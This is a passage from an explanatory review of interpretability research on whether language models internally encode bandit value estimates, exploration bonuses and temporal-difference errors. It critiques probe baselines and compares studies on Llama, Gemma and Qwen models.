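A probe can also succeed because simple features of the text, such as the averages in a summarised history, reveal the answer. In other areas, researchers check for this by training a second classifier on the words alone. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) did this for a probe that detects when a model tells users what they want to hear. For Gemma-3-12B, the word classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model only if the probe beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer.

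This rule is too strict for bandits if the text classifier is powerful enough. The value estimate is a function of the history, so a program that counts the blue lines and their rewards can calculate it exactly, and no probe could do better. Testing whether the probe beats particular shortcuts is more useful.

One shortcut is to use only the latest rewards. Suppose each button's chance of a reward is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and blue has been pressed 10 times. Its last reward alone predicts 29% of the variation in its value estimate, and the average of its last three rewards predicts 61%. A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.6 on a model that ignores the first seven presses. To test for this, the researcher can compare two histories in which blue has the same number of wins, early in one and late in the other. A model that holds the ordinary average should have the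 same value for both.

A probe could predict much of the exploration bonus from the length of the prompt. If a player divides its presses evenly among five buttons, each button's bonus falls from 1.22 after 20 rounds to 0.68 after 100, while the prompt grows longer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes the number of characters among its text baselines for this reason. Bandit researchers can keep the number of rounds, t, fixed unless they are testing its effect.

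*Represented but misread* (2026) used another baseline, a probe on the average of the token embeddings. For a raw history, this average reflects how often each colour and each reward appears, so it contains every button's pull count but not which rewards belong to which colour. A pull-count probe may therefore not beat this baseline at all. A value probe that clearly beats it must be using links between colours and rewards, which the model can form only by processing the text.

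An untrained network also mixes information from earlier tokens, so a probe may succeed on a model that never learned to estimate value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and found regions that seemed to predict social emotions, warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Researchers should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model for comparison.

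### Decodable but not used

A probe can pass these checks and still find a quantity that the model doesn't use for its answer. Darade and Thorat (2026) showed this in *Represented Is Not Computed* with small transformers trained to find one digit of a number in another base. The model reads a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at 0. The obvious method is to compute B^D, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder after dividing by B. When N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, this gives 15, because 255/16 rounds down to 15 and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15.

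The models answered 99.83% of new problems correctly, and linear probes decoded every step of this method. At the token for D, the probes decoded B^D with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96, while a linear formula using N, B and D directly reached only 0.25 and 0.50. Probes on untrained copies of the models did surprisingly well on some of these quantities, but training improved the scores. The final answer became decodable late in the model, which is consistent with the method.

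Darade and Thorat then tested which information at the token for D the model used to produce its output. They used a form of activation patching, replacing what the output positions read from that token with information from a second problem. If the output relied on the quotient, changing any of the three inputs in the second problem should have affected the answer. The answer never changed when the two problems differed only in N or only in B. When they differed only in D, the model gave the second problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output therefore depended on the digit position and not on the quotient at the same token.

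The researchers searched for the connections that mattered most and found that N, B and D mostly reached the output by separate routes. They did not work out how the model combines them there, so it may still do some form of division at the end. They suggest that the quotient could be a side effect, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token, and calculations that are useful at the output may also run where they have no use.

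An exploration bonus could be a side effect in the same way. A researcher could test this with two histories that differ only in purple's record, which is 1 win in 3 presses in one and 4 wins in 12 in the other. Purple's value estimate is the same in both, but its bonus is about twice as large in the first. If swapping what the final token reads from purple's name between the two histories doesn't change the model's preference for purple, the model isn't using a bonus from the name token, even if a probe can decode one there.

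## What did the direct test on Llama 3 8B find?

In a poster on Llama 3 8B, Cohen and colleagues searched the model's activations for both value estimates and exploration bonuses in a bandit problem and found neither. This appears to be the only study that has looked for both in a language model. They also trained a classifier that could tell greedy histories from "anti-greedy" ones, and tried without success to steer the model's choices.

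### The poster and its prompts

Isaac Cohen and Hiten Malhotra, both computer scientists, made the poster with psychologist William Hayes for Binghamton University's *2025 Research Days*, where students present their work. It is a single page of bullet points and plots, not a peer-reviewed paper, and omits many details a paper would normally include.

The group first tested behaviour by repeating part of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' five-button experiment and plotting how often each player lost track of the best button. Their written results don't cover how well Llama played, which matters because a model that just repeats familiar buttons doesn't need a value estimate.

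To study the activations, the group wrote the histories into the prompts instead of letting Llama make the choices. Each prompt described the five coloured buttons and then listed earlier choices, made by epsilon-greedy in some prompts and by UCB in others. The group saved Llama's activations after every layer at the token for the selected colour.

### Telling greedy from anti-greedy histories

Cohen and colleagues trained a classifier on five principal components to tell whether a prompt contained a greedy or an anti-greedy history. In some layers, it was right more than 90% of the time. This is unlikely to be luck unless they used very few prompts. With its six adjustable parameters, the classifier could perfectly separate 12 randomly labelled prompts about half the time, but with 300 it would typically get only about 55% right, even on the prompts used to fit it. The group doesn't say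 whether it measured accuracy on new prompts.

The classifier's labels came from the prompts, so it identified the kind of history Llama had read. It did not predict whether Llama itself was about to make a greedy choice, although the written results describe it as telling whether "a decision" was greedy.

### An unsuccessful steering vector

The group then calculated the average difference between the activations for greedy and anti-greedy histories, and inserted this vector while Llama was running. They concluded that this did not make the model more or less greedy. Llama was slightly greedier when they subtracted twice the vector than when they added the same amount. If the vector was the greedy average minus the anti-greedy average, as their wording suggests, this small effect was the opposite of the expected one.

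Failures like this are common. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which steering was unreliable or counterproductive. The method it examines also takes the difference between two averages.

The choice of token may have contributed. Once the model has read the selected colour, it predicts what follows rather than which button to choose. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much the source of a steering vector matters, using behaviours such as mentioning cats, writing with emojis and refusing requests. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the poster's model, vectors from the last token of a prompt, just before the answer, had an average success rate of 34%. The rate was 6% for vectors from the last token of an answer that followed the prompt and showed the desired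 behaviour.

None of these behaviours involved a bandit, so the comparison doesn't prove that a vector from an earlier token would have worked for Cohen and colleagues. But it gives a plausible reason why an easily detected difference might have little effect on choices. Steering has worked in at least one other exploration task. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) reports that steering changed how often models switched between groups of related words.

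### No association with value or uncertainty

The group used histories generated by UCB and checked, at every layer, whether individual neurons were associated with the buttons' value estimates or with the uncertainty bonus that makes UCB explore. They report that they were "not able to predict the activations using UCB or Greedy values". "Greedy values" are the value estimates. "UCB values" would normally mean the value estimate plus the bonus, but the method and the figure caption suggest that the group tested the bonus separately.

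They don't report a probe that combines many neurons, so the result applies only to single neurons.

### Why the classifier could still succeed

The classifier's success is compatible with the missing association, because greedy and anti-greedy histories differ as texts. Suppose every history has 50 button presses, and each press gives a reward 60% of the time in greedy histories and 40% of the time in anti-greedy ones. Greedy histories would then contain 30 rewards on average and anti-greedy ones 20. A classifier that counted the rewards and ignored the button colours would be right about 92% of the time, without a value estimate for any button.

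Repetition could be an even easier clue. An epsilon-greedy player with ε = 0.1 and a stable favourite presses the same button twice in a row about 85% of the time, compared with 20% for a player that chooses at random. The group doesn't define "anti-greedy", so it is unclear how strong each clue was in its prompts.

The classifier also had an easier task. It had to give only one yes-or-no answer for each history, and never had to distinguish a greedy history in which blue had paid out 60% of the time from one in which it had paid out 30%. The search for value estimates depended on such differences. That search also used only UCB histories, so it lacked the contrast between greedy and anti-greedy prompts.

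### What the poster leaves out

Cohen and colleagues don't report the number of prompts, the statistical test, or any correction for multiple comparisons. Testing two quantities against 131,072 neurons takes at least 262,144 comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level, a correlation would need to be about 0.5 to be significant with 100 prompts, but only about 0.1 with 2,800. Without a correction, thousands of neurons should have passed by chance, so the group must have used some other standard to conclude that there was no association.

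They also don't say whether they analysed the five buttons separately. Suppose one neuron's activation always equals blue's value estimate, and the five buttons' estimates are independent but have the same average and spread. The neuron then explains 100% of the variation in blue's estimates, but only 4% of the variation across all buttons if the researcher pools them and pairs each activation with all five estimates.

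The definition of Q is also ambiguous. The poster defines it as "mean reward received for each arm/ no. of times it was picked". The group probably meant the total reward divided by the number of picks, which is the ordinary average, but taken literally, the phrase means dividing that average by the number of picks again. The table shows how much this would matter for the five buttons in the earlier example.

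| Button | Average reward, S/N | Average divided again by N | UCB bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.60 | 0.030 | 0.63 |
| Green | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.81 |
| Red | 0.44 | 0.049 | 0.93 |
| Yellow | 0.50 | 0.083 | 1.14 |
| Purple | 0.33 | 0.111 | 1.61 |

The literal version ranks blue last and purple first. Its correlation with the bonus is 0.98, so a test that used it could hardly distinguish value from the bonus. The group gives no formula for the uncertainty term either.

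It is also unclear whether the histories were raw or summarised, since the method section mentions both a "problem summary" and a "choice history". If they were summarised, the text already contained the averages.

The poster's abstract in the university's repository covers the classifier and the failed steering, but doesn't mention that the study found no association with value and uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues write in it that the classifier's accuracy highlights the model's "internally consistent representations". Someone who read only the abstract could easily think the study found evidence of value estimates.

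A longer paper could settle these points, but as of October 2026 neither the group nor anyone else appears to have published a follow-up or replication. Hayes's selected publications on Binghamton University's *Our Faculty* page don't include one.

### An earlier test on Gemma 7B

Hayes had already worked on a similar analysis that had a different result. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri examined Gemma 7B, a Google model without chat training, in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025). Their earlier preprint, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), contains most of the details missing from the poster.

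The model read a 40-round history of eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Each round showed what both machines in a pair had paid. The model then chose between machines in all 28 possible pairings, without seeing any more payouts.

These new pairings separate two kinds of value. A machine's absolute value is its average payout, while its relative value depends on whether it usually paid more than its original partner. The $27 machine has the higher absolute value, but the $18 machine has the higher relative value because it was the better machine in its original pair and the $27 machine was the worse in its own.

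The researchers ran the test 100 times, which gave 2,800 choices. For each choice, they recorded the activity of the 3,072 neurons in the final layer at the last token before the answer. They used regression to predict each neuron's activity from the differences in absolute and relative value between the two machines on offer, with a strict threshold of p < 0.001/6,144. They did this with a standard prompt, which listed the payouts, and with one that added an explicit comparison after each round.

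| Neurons significantly associated with | Standard prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value only | 481 (16%) | 0 (0%) |
| Relative value only | 11 (0.4%) | 2,140 (70%) |
| Both | 106 (3%) | 59 (2%) |
| Neither | 2,474 (81%) | 873 (28%) |

Testing neurons one by one can therefore find value-related signals in a language model about the size of Llama 3 8B. With the standard prompt, the test found them in Gemma even though Gemma's choices showed only weak evidence of learning.

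However, these signals may not be value estimates for individual machines. With the comparison prompt, Gemma chose the machine with the higher relative value 91% of the time, so a neuron that tracked which of the two listed machines Gemma was about to choose would also have tracked relative value. The regression did not include Gemma's choice, and a signal about that choice is most likely to appear in the final layer. The wording of the comparisons may also have contributed, because it identified which machine had paid more.

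The experiment can't show whether Gemma had an exploration bonus. The history included both machines' payouts in every round, so Gemma had the same number of observations for each machine and no less-tried option to explore.

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why only one found an association. Hayes and colleagues tested differences between two options just before the choice, using payouts that stayed close to their averages, which were up to $21 apart. Cohen and colleagues looked for the values of five buttons at a token where the choice was already in the text, after histories in which each reward was 1 or 0.

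## Where have value estimates and prediction errors been found?

Researchers have found value-related signals in language models on several tasks other than bandits. Demircan and colleagues found units in Llama 3 70B whose activity tracks the errors of a standard learning algorithm, and the model played worse when they switched one of these units off. Xu and colleagues found neurons that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Neither group used a bandit with random rewards, and "value" means something different in each study.

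### Temporal-difference errors

In a bandit, a choice affects only the next reward. Demircan and colleagues studied tasks in which a choice also affects what the player can do later. They compared Llama with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. When the agent takes action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it calculates the TD error

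δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and corrects its estimate by a fraction α of that error:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and was 0.99 in all the group's tasks.

Suppose each round of a game has two choices. Going left leads to an orange, where the two actions give 0 and 5 points. Going right leads to an apple, where they give 2 and 8. The first choice earns no points. An agent whose estimates all start at 0 goes right and then happens to pick the action that gives 8. Its TD error for that action is 8, and with a learning rate of α = 0.1, its estimate for the action rises to 0.8.

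When the agent goes right in the next round, it again receives no reward, but it reaches a state whose estimated value is now 0.8. The TD error for the first choice is therefore 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. The value of the 8 points gradually moves back to the choice that led to them. After enough rounds, going right has a value of 7.92 and going left has a value of 4.95. A "myopic" agent, which has γ = 0, would value both at 0 because neither gives an immediate reward.

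In a bandit, the TD error is just r − Q, so the myopic agent is the same as the Q-learning agent, and the TD error is hard to distinguish from the reward. For example, if rewards are 0 or 1 and accurate value estimates vary between arms with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a neuron that encoded only the last reward would have a correlation of 0.92 with the TD error. The tasks in this study separate the TD error from the reward better, because a fully learned reward no longer causes an error.

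### The two-step task

The group's first task had the same structure as the fruit game. Llama played 100 games with fixed rewards. In each game, it took over after the seven random rounds and read the full record of earlier rounds before each choice.

Llama 3 70B scored well above chance and often found the best pair of choices. Llama 3 8B, the size that Cohen and colleagues examined, stayed roughly at chance, so all further analyses used the larger model. The positive findings therefore come from a model about nine times as large, on a task that the smaller one couldn't do. The 8B model may still have value estimates in a bandit, which is easier because the agent doesn't need to pass value back from later choices to earlier ones.

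The researchers then tested which learning rule best predicted the 70B model's choices. They scored each rule by its negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −ln(p) over all choices, where p is the probability that the rule assigned to the action Llama chose. Lower scores mean better predictions.

| Rule | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 |
| Myopic Q-learning | 2,864 |
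| Repeating earlier actions | 5,745 |

Q-learning predicted the choices better than the myopic rule (p = 0.001 in a paired test across the 100 games), but the difference per choice is small. If the scores cover only the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave a typical choice a probability of about 55%, compared with 54% for the myopic rule and 50% for guessing.

The repetition rule scored worse than guessing, which could not have happened if the fit had been able to reduce the tendency to repeat to zero. The result is therefore evidence against only the particular strength of repetition that Demircan and colleagues tested. They suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning rule in future work.

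A reviewer raised a simpler explanation, a "look-up" rule in which the player finds the best round so far and favours whatever it did in the same state in that round, without estimating values. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than this rule too.

### A latent that follows surprises

The group trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) per layer on the two-step game and on two variants in which either the rewards or the effects of the first choice changed partway through. These changes produce large TD errors mid-game.

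Some latents tracked immediate rewards and others tracked Q-learning values, and the correlations grew gradually over the layers. The latent that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so the two share about a third of their variation. This correlation is somewhat too high because it was selected as the highest of many, but there were enough recordings that chance selection alone is unlikely to explain it.

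The games with sudden changes are stronger evidence than the exact correlation. In an ordinary game, TD errors tend to shrink as the player learns and the prompt gets longer, so a latent that faded with prompt length would also correlate with the TD error. But in the example games the group plotted, the latent in layer 34 jumped when a reward or a transition changed unexpectedly, which a response to prompt length would not produce.

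The researchers tested whether the model relied on this latent by setting it to zero before every choice. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and Q-learning predicted its choices less accurately. Ablating the least correlated latent in the same layer didn't make the choices fit Q-learning any worse, so the SAE's imperfect reconstruction can't explain the worse fit. This control is weaker at ruling out general damage to the model, because a latent with a very low correlation may also have little effect on anything.

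The group also multiplied the latent by −10 and found that latents in later layers correlated much less with both Q-values and TD errors. (The October 2024 preprint by Demircan and colleagues describes this as clamping the latent, but the conference version describes it as scaling.) Multiplying by −10 is a drastic change because the SAE never produces negative latent values. The group compared the result only with the unaltered model, so it is unclear how much of the drop in correlation is specific to this latent.

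The published results show that the latent affects how well Llama plays the game and the signals in later layers, but they don't show that Llama uses it to update value estimates as Q-learning does. A more specific test would raise the latent after a particular outcome and check whether Llama becomes more likely to repeat the action that led to it.

The two-step task also required little exploration. If the random choices in the first seven rounds were equally likely to pick each action, there was an 87% chance that they included the best pair before Llama made any decision. The rewards didn't vary, so seeing that pair once was enough to learn its reward. A model could do well without keeping track of how often it had tried each action.

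### Predicting a player in a grid

For the second task, the group trained 50 Q-learning agents to move from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal in a 5×5 grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for every other move. Llama read an agent's moves and rewards as text and predicted each next move. Cohen and colleagues also wrote another player's history into the prompt.

Llama's predictions improved as the history grew, but copying repeated moves could explain this. To test whether Llama used the rewards, the researchers kept the moves the same and replaced the rewards with random +1s and −1s. Llama's predictions got worse, which shows that it used the rewards. Removing the rewards also made its predictions worse, but only later in the history. Swapping the plus and minus signs had a smaller effect.

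The group again looked for latents that tracked the agent's values and TD errors. Correlations were generally higher for the agent's real Q-values than for myopic values or the values of an agent trained on random rewards. Several latents from layer 40 onwards correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or more. When the researchers set four of these latents to zero, each in a different layer, Llama's predictions became significantly worse. Ablating the least correlated latents in the same layers had very little effect.

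These correlations are higher than those in the two-step task, but they could also more easily arise for other reasons. In the grid, the group calculated the TD error from the whole history so far, which smooths it. A smooth curve can correlate with any latent that drifts slowly as the text grows, a problem that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein described in brain data.

The Q-values also correlate with the distance to the goal. Under these rewards, each extra move lowers the value of the best action by about 1, from 1 when the goal is one move away to −0.01 at two moves, −1.01 at three and −2.00 at four. The prompt gives the player's coordinates, so a latent that tracked distance could closely match the values, as the probes did in Fang and Rajan's small grids. Comparing the latents with values learned from random rewards doesn't rule out that they track distance.

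The look-up rule predicted moves in this grid about as well as Llama did, because the agents eventually followed nearly the same path every time. The group therefore built a 7×7 grid with a random starting point in each round. In this grid, the look-up rule stayed around chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. Llama did much better than the rule in states that agents had passed through earlier but never started from. The SAE latents correlated more strongly with Q-values than with look-up values in both grids, and the difference was larger in the 7×7 grid. This is good evidence that Llama combines information from different rounds instead of copying the best one.

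The grid still doesn't test for an exploration bonus. The agents explored using the epsilon-greedy rule, with ε falling to zero over the first 15 rounds, and this rule doesn't favour actions that have been tried less.

### Prediction errors without rewards

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words generated by a random walk on a network of 15 words, in which each word had four neighbours. The words formed three groups of five, with a few links between groups. The walk chose among the four neighbours at random, so even perfect knowledge of the network would give only 25% accuracy in predicting the next word. Llama reached an average accuracy of 24.3%.

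TD learning can also estimate where a walk will go. The successor representation, a table M, gives the expected number of future visits to every word from the current one, with later visits counting less. For a move from word s to word s′, the error is

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

where 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the current word and 0 for all the others. The error is now a list with one number per word, but the calculation is the same as before, with visits in place of rewards.

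Llama's latents matched the successor representation better than a simpler table of how often each word follows each other word, with maximum correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. The difference was larger for the error signals, with correlations of 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for the surprise calculated from the counts. Setting the best TD latent, in layer 64, to zero reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. It also weakened the match with the successor representation in later layers, but the correlation with the TD error recovered quickly.

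This supports the view that Llama computes something like TD errors for more than one purpose, but it also makes it less clear what the latents in the other tasks represent. A general signal for unexpected events would rise after a surprising reward even if the model had no separate estimate of how good each action was. Each task had its own SAEs, so the results don't show whether the same latent responds to surprises in all three.

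Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The grid and network results were similar to Llama's. In the two-step task, both models played worse than Llama and Q-learning predicted their choices less well, but their latents had similar correlations with TD errors. A model can therefore have latents that correlate with TD errors without learning the game as well as Llama did. Demircan and colleagues show no ablations for these two models, so the causal evidence comes from Llama alone.

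### Neurons that predict correct answers

Xu and colleagues use "value" for the chance that a model will answer a question correctly. If s is the text so far and r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

V(s) = E[r | s]

The value of a state s is the expected result if the model continues from s in its usual way. If a model solves a maths problem in 7 of 10 attempts, the value before it starts writing is about 0.7.

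The group trained its neural-network probe with a form of TD learning that minimizes the sum of squared errors of two kinds. The first is the difference between the prediction at the end of an answer and whether the answer was correct. The second is the difference between the prediction at each earlier token and the prediction at the following token. Training the probe this way doesn't show that the language model itself learns by TD learning.

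They then tested the probe on new questions, at the last token before the answer. They measured the probability that a question the model went on to answer correctly got a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Removing inputs with small weights had little effect on this measure, even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. They called the remaining neurons "value neurons".

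The predictions were only modestly accurate, with an average score of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 for a prediction based only on question length. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted better than the value neurons. The comparison slightly favoured the neurons because the researchers used the pruning level that worked best. At the end of a completed answer, the score was mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe could also use signs of success or failure in the answer.

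The ablation results are much more striking. The researchers took a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained for reasoning, set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The unaltered model scored 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons that predict the next token | Neurons with the largest weights | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
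|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

Wanda is a method for deciding which parts of a network to remove. The value neurons are clearly important to this model, but their function is harder to establish, because a model might stop solving problems for reasons other than losing the ability to estimate success.

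The group argued that the neurons are specific to reward because ablating them in layer 2 reduced accuracy on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points but hardly changed it on two tests of factual recall. But slight general damage could produce the same pattern, because reasoning problems usually require much longer answers. If an ablation gave every token a 0.2% chance of making the answer wrong, it would ruin about 63% of 500-token solutions and only 2% of 10-token answers.

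Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary evidence. They note that the neurons they selected may overlap with neurons that have very large activations, and that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. When they ablated neurons chosen for large activations and three related sets in layer 2, accuracy on MATH500 fell by at most 9.4 points, but they list the overlap as an open problem. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

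The group also trained probes on the original Qwen 2.5 7B, before its reasoning training. At the 1% level, the overlap implies that about 16 of 36 value neurons were the same in both models, when chance would give less than one. Training with rewards apparently did not create these neurons from scratch, so ordinary training may be able to produce such signals.

### Errors in the middle of an answer

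The same group looked for neurons that signal a change in the chance of success, and called them "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed when started just before a paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed when started just after it, the TD error for that paragraph is about 0.5.

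They trained another probe to predict this error and again found that a small share of the neurons was enough. To focus on important steps, they used only paragraphs in which the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. Even then, the average rank correlation over all layers was 0.28 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and it fell to 0.15 when they included changes above 0.1. In many answers, most paragraphs probably have no clear change, so the probe may be of little use for most of a solution.

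In the examples the group chose to plot, the activation of one neuron in layer 5 rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a mistake. Ablating 20% of the neurons in earlier layers, selected using the value probe, shifted this neuron's peaks and troughs, while ablating random neurons mostly preserved them. The group did not report ablating the dopamine neurons.

Using the probe to choose between possible next paragraphs raised average accuracy on MATH500 to 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. This confirms that the activations contain information about which steps help. The selection took place outside the models, so the result doesn't show that the models use that information.

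Neither kind of neuron gives the kind of value estimate a bandit algorithm needs. The prompts contain no history of rewards, so the model must estimate V(s), its chance of success, from the question and what it learned in training. V(s) is also a single number for the whole situation, so it can't show which of five buttons is best. The nearest equivalent in a bandit would be the model's chance of winning on its next press, whichever button that is. A model could estimate this from the overall share of wins without comparing the buttons.

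### Learned and stated values

The difference between raw and summarised histories is one case of a broader difference between learned values, which the model has to work out from rewards, and stated values, which the text gives directly, as in "blue pays out 60% of the time".

In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), a model attempted a task several times and saw all its earlier attempts and their scores before each new one. Its answers improved over time, and it performed worse when the researchers replaced every score with 0.

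They then measured attention in Qwen3-32B on a writing task. For each of 100 questions, they put five earlier attempts in the prompt and labelled each with a reward of 1 or 10 at random. They compared the model's attention to each attempt with its attention when every reward was 1. Since the text of the attempts was the same in both cases, any systematic difference had to come from the labels.

Of the 2,048 attention heads in the last 32 layers, 597 responded significantly to the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to attempts with high rewards and 348 more to those with low rewards. With 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is enough for significance, so the reward could explain less than 1% of the variation in a significant head's attention.

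A model that learns a bandit task from a raw history must be sensitive to rewards, but attending more to successful attempts isn't the same as averaging rewards. That attention could also help the model copy what worked before without estimating values. Song and colleagues didn't ablate the heads, so their results don't show which heads influence the next answer. A head might also respond to the numbers 1 and 10 themselves, whether or not the model treats them as rewards.

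Work from 2026 that traced stated pain and pleasure through Gemma 2 9B has the same limitation when applied to bandit problems. The prompt supplies those values, so the model doesn't have to learn them from experience.

### The findings side by side

The table includes Hayes and colleagues' earlier study of Gemma 7B because it is the only study here in which payouts varied randomly around an average.

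| Study | Model | Quantity | Task | Method | Causal test | Bearing on bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demircan and colleagues, two-step task | Llama 3 70B | Q-values and TD error, learned | Two choices per round, fixed rewards | Correlation with SAE latents | Ablating one latent worsened play | Learning from rewards, but with little need to explore |
| Demircan and colleagues, grid | Llama 3 70B | Q-values and TD error, learned | Predicting another player's moves | Correlation with SAE latents | Ablating four latents worsened predictions | Values from a written history, but distance is a possible explanation |
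| Demircan and colleagues, network | Llama 3 70B | Expected visits and TD error, learned | Predicting the next word, no rewards | Correlation with SAE latents | Ablating one latent lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% | Prediction errors without value estimates for actions |
| Xu and colleagues, value neurons | Qwen 2.5 7B and others | Chance of a correct answer | Mainly maths and other reasoning | Pruned neural-network probe | Ablating 1% of neurons in a layer lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 20.3% on average | One value for the situation, not one per arm |
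| Xu and colleagues, dopamine neurons | Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B | Change in the chance of a correct answer | Maths | Pruned neural-network probe | None on the neurons themselves | Errors about the model's own reasoning, not about rewards in a history |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Reward of each attempt, stated | Creative writing | Correlation with attention | Changed the reward labels, but did not ablate heads | Sensitivity to rewards, without evidence of averaging |
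| Hayes and colleagues | Gemma 7B | Difference in value between two machines, learned | Slot machines with varying payouts | Regression on single neurons | None | Closest to bandit values, but payouts for both machines were always visible |

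## Has an exploration bonus or a signal of uncertainty been found?

Language models contain signals related to exploration, but nobody appears to have found an exploration bonus that a model adds to a value estimate. Pan and colleagues found a latent in Llama 3.1 70B that correlates with how rarely the model has used an option. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) made a model explore more in a bandit by adding a vector to its activations. They built the vector from the model's uncertainty about its next choice, which differs from its uncertainty about an arm.

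### Exploring in Little Alchemy 2

The study by Pan and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, used the video game Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which 3,452 (1.3%) produce anything. The rules are fixed, so repeating a pair gives no new information.

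The elements don't pay random rewards that a player could average. Their value lies in what they lead to, which the researchers call empowerment. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. For a pair of elements A and B, empowerment is

E(A, B) = P(A and B combine) × Σᵢ P(the result is i) × E(i)

where E(i) is the empowerment of the resulting element i. The researchers took these values from a neural network that an earlier study of human players had used. They then raised an element's empowerment after a success and lowered it slightly after a failure. Empowerment is the nearest thing in this game to a value estimate, but much of it comes from the meaning of the words instead of the history.

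The study measured uncertainty with the UCB-style formula U = √(ln T / (n + 1)), where T is the number of trials so far and n is the number of times the player has used an element. After 100 trials, U is 0.39 for an element used 30 times, 1.24 for one used twice, and 2.15 for one just discovered.

In 500 trials, Llama 3.1 8B discovered 9 elements on average and the 70B version discovered 25, compared with 42 for human players. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering, discovered 85 and 177.

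Pan and colleagues used a regression to predict whether a player would choose an element, based on the element's uncertainty, its empowerment and the trial number. Most of the language models had an empowerment weight near zero, which led the team to conclude that these models explored mainly on the basis of uncertainty. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, increased the weight on uncertainty but not on empowerment.

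Less repetition could explain part of that rise. The models repeated earlier combinations less often at higher temperatures, and the regression had no term for repetition, unlike the regression Zhang and colleagues used for bandits. If randomness makes a player repeat combinations less, the uncertainty weight goes up even if the player has no preference for rarely used elements.

### A latent in layer 2

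The group then trained an SAE for each layer of the two Llama models. In the 70B model, the latent that correlated most strongly with uncertainty (0.73) was in layer 2 of 80, and the one that correlated most strongly with empowerment (0.55) was in layer 72.

Each correlation is the highest among 655,360 latents (8,192 in each of 80 layers), but picking the highest would not by itself produce a correlation as large as 0.73 unless there were very few independent recordings. It is harder to determine what the latent represents.

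The result may simply reflect how often an element's name appears in the prompt. Each time the model uses water, the trial history gains another "water", so the number of mentions rises with n. In the earlier example with pull counts from 1 to 20, a plain count had a correlation of −0.83 with the bonus. That is stronger than the correlation the group found, so the result gives no reason to prefer a bonus over a count.

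A transformer could compute such a signal in its first few layers. An attention head that used the start token to count n earlier mentions of "water", as in the bandit construction, would produce 1/(n + 1), the fraction that appears in U. This only requires matching identical words, so layer 2 is a plausible place to find the signal.

The latent may not depend on the trial history. Pan and colleagues describe a prompt with the game's rules, the current inventory and the trial history, but they don't specify which mention of each element they recorded. If the inventory comes first and they recorded there, the activations can't reflect the trials listed after it. They could still correlate with U, because water, fire, earth and air are available from the start and have more time to build up high counts. A latent that responded to those four words would tend to be low when U was high, or the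 reverse. An element's position in the inventory could also predict U if the list followed the order of discovery.

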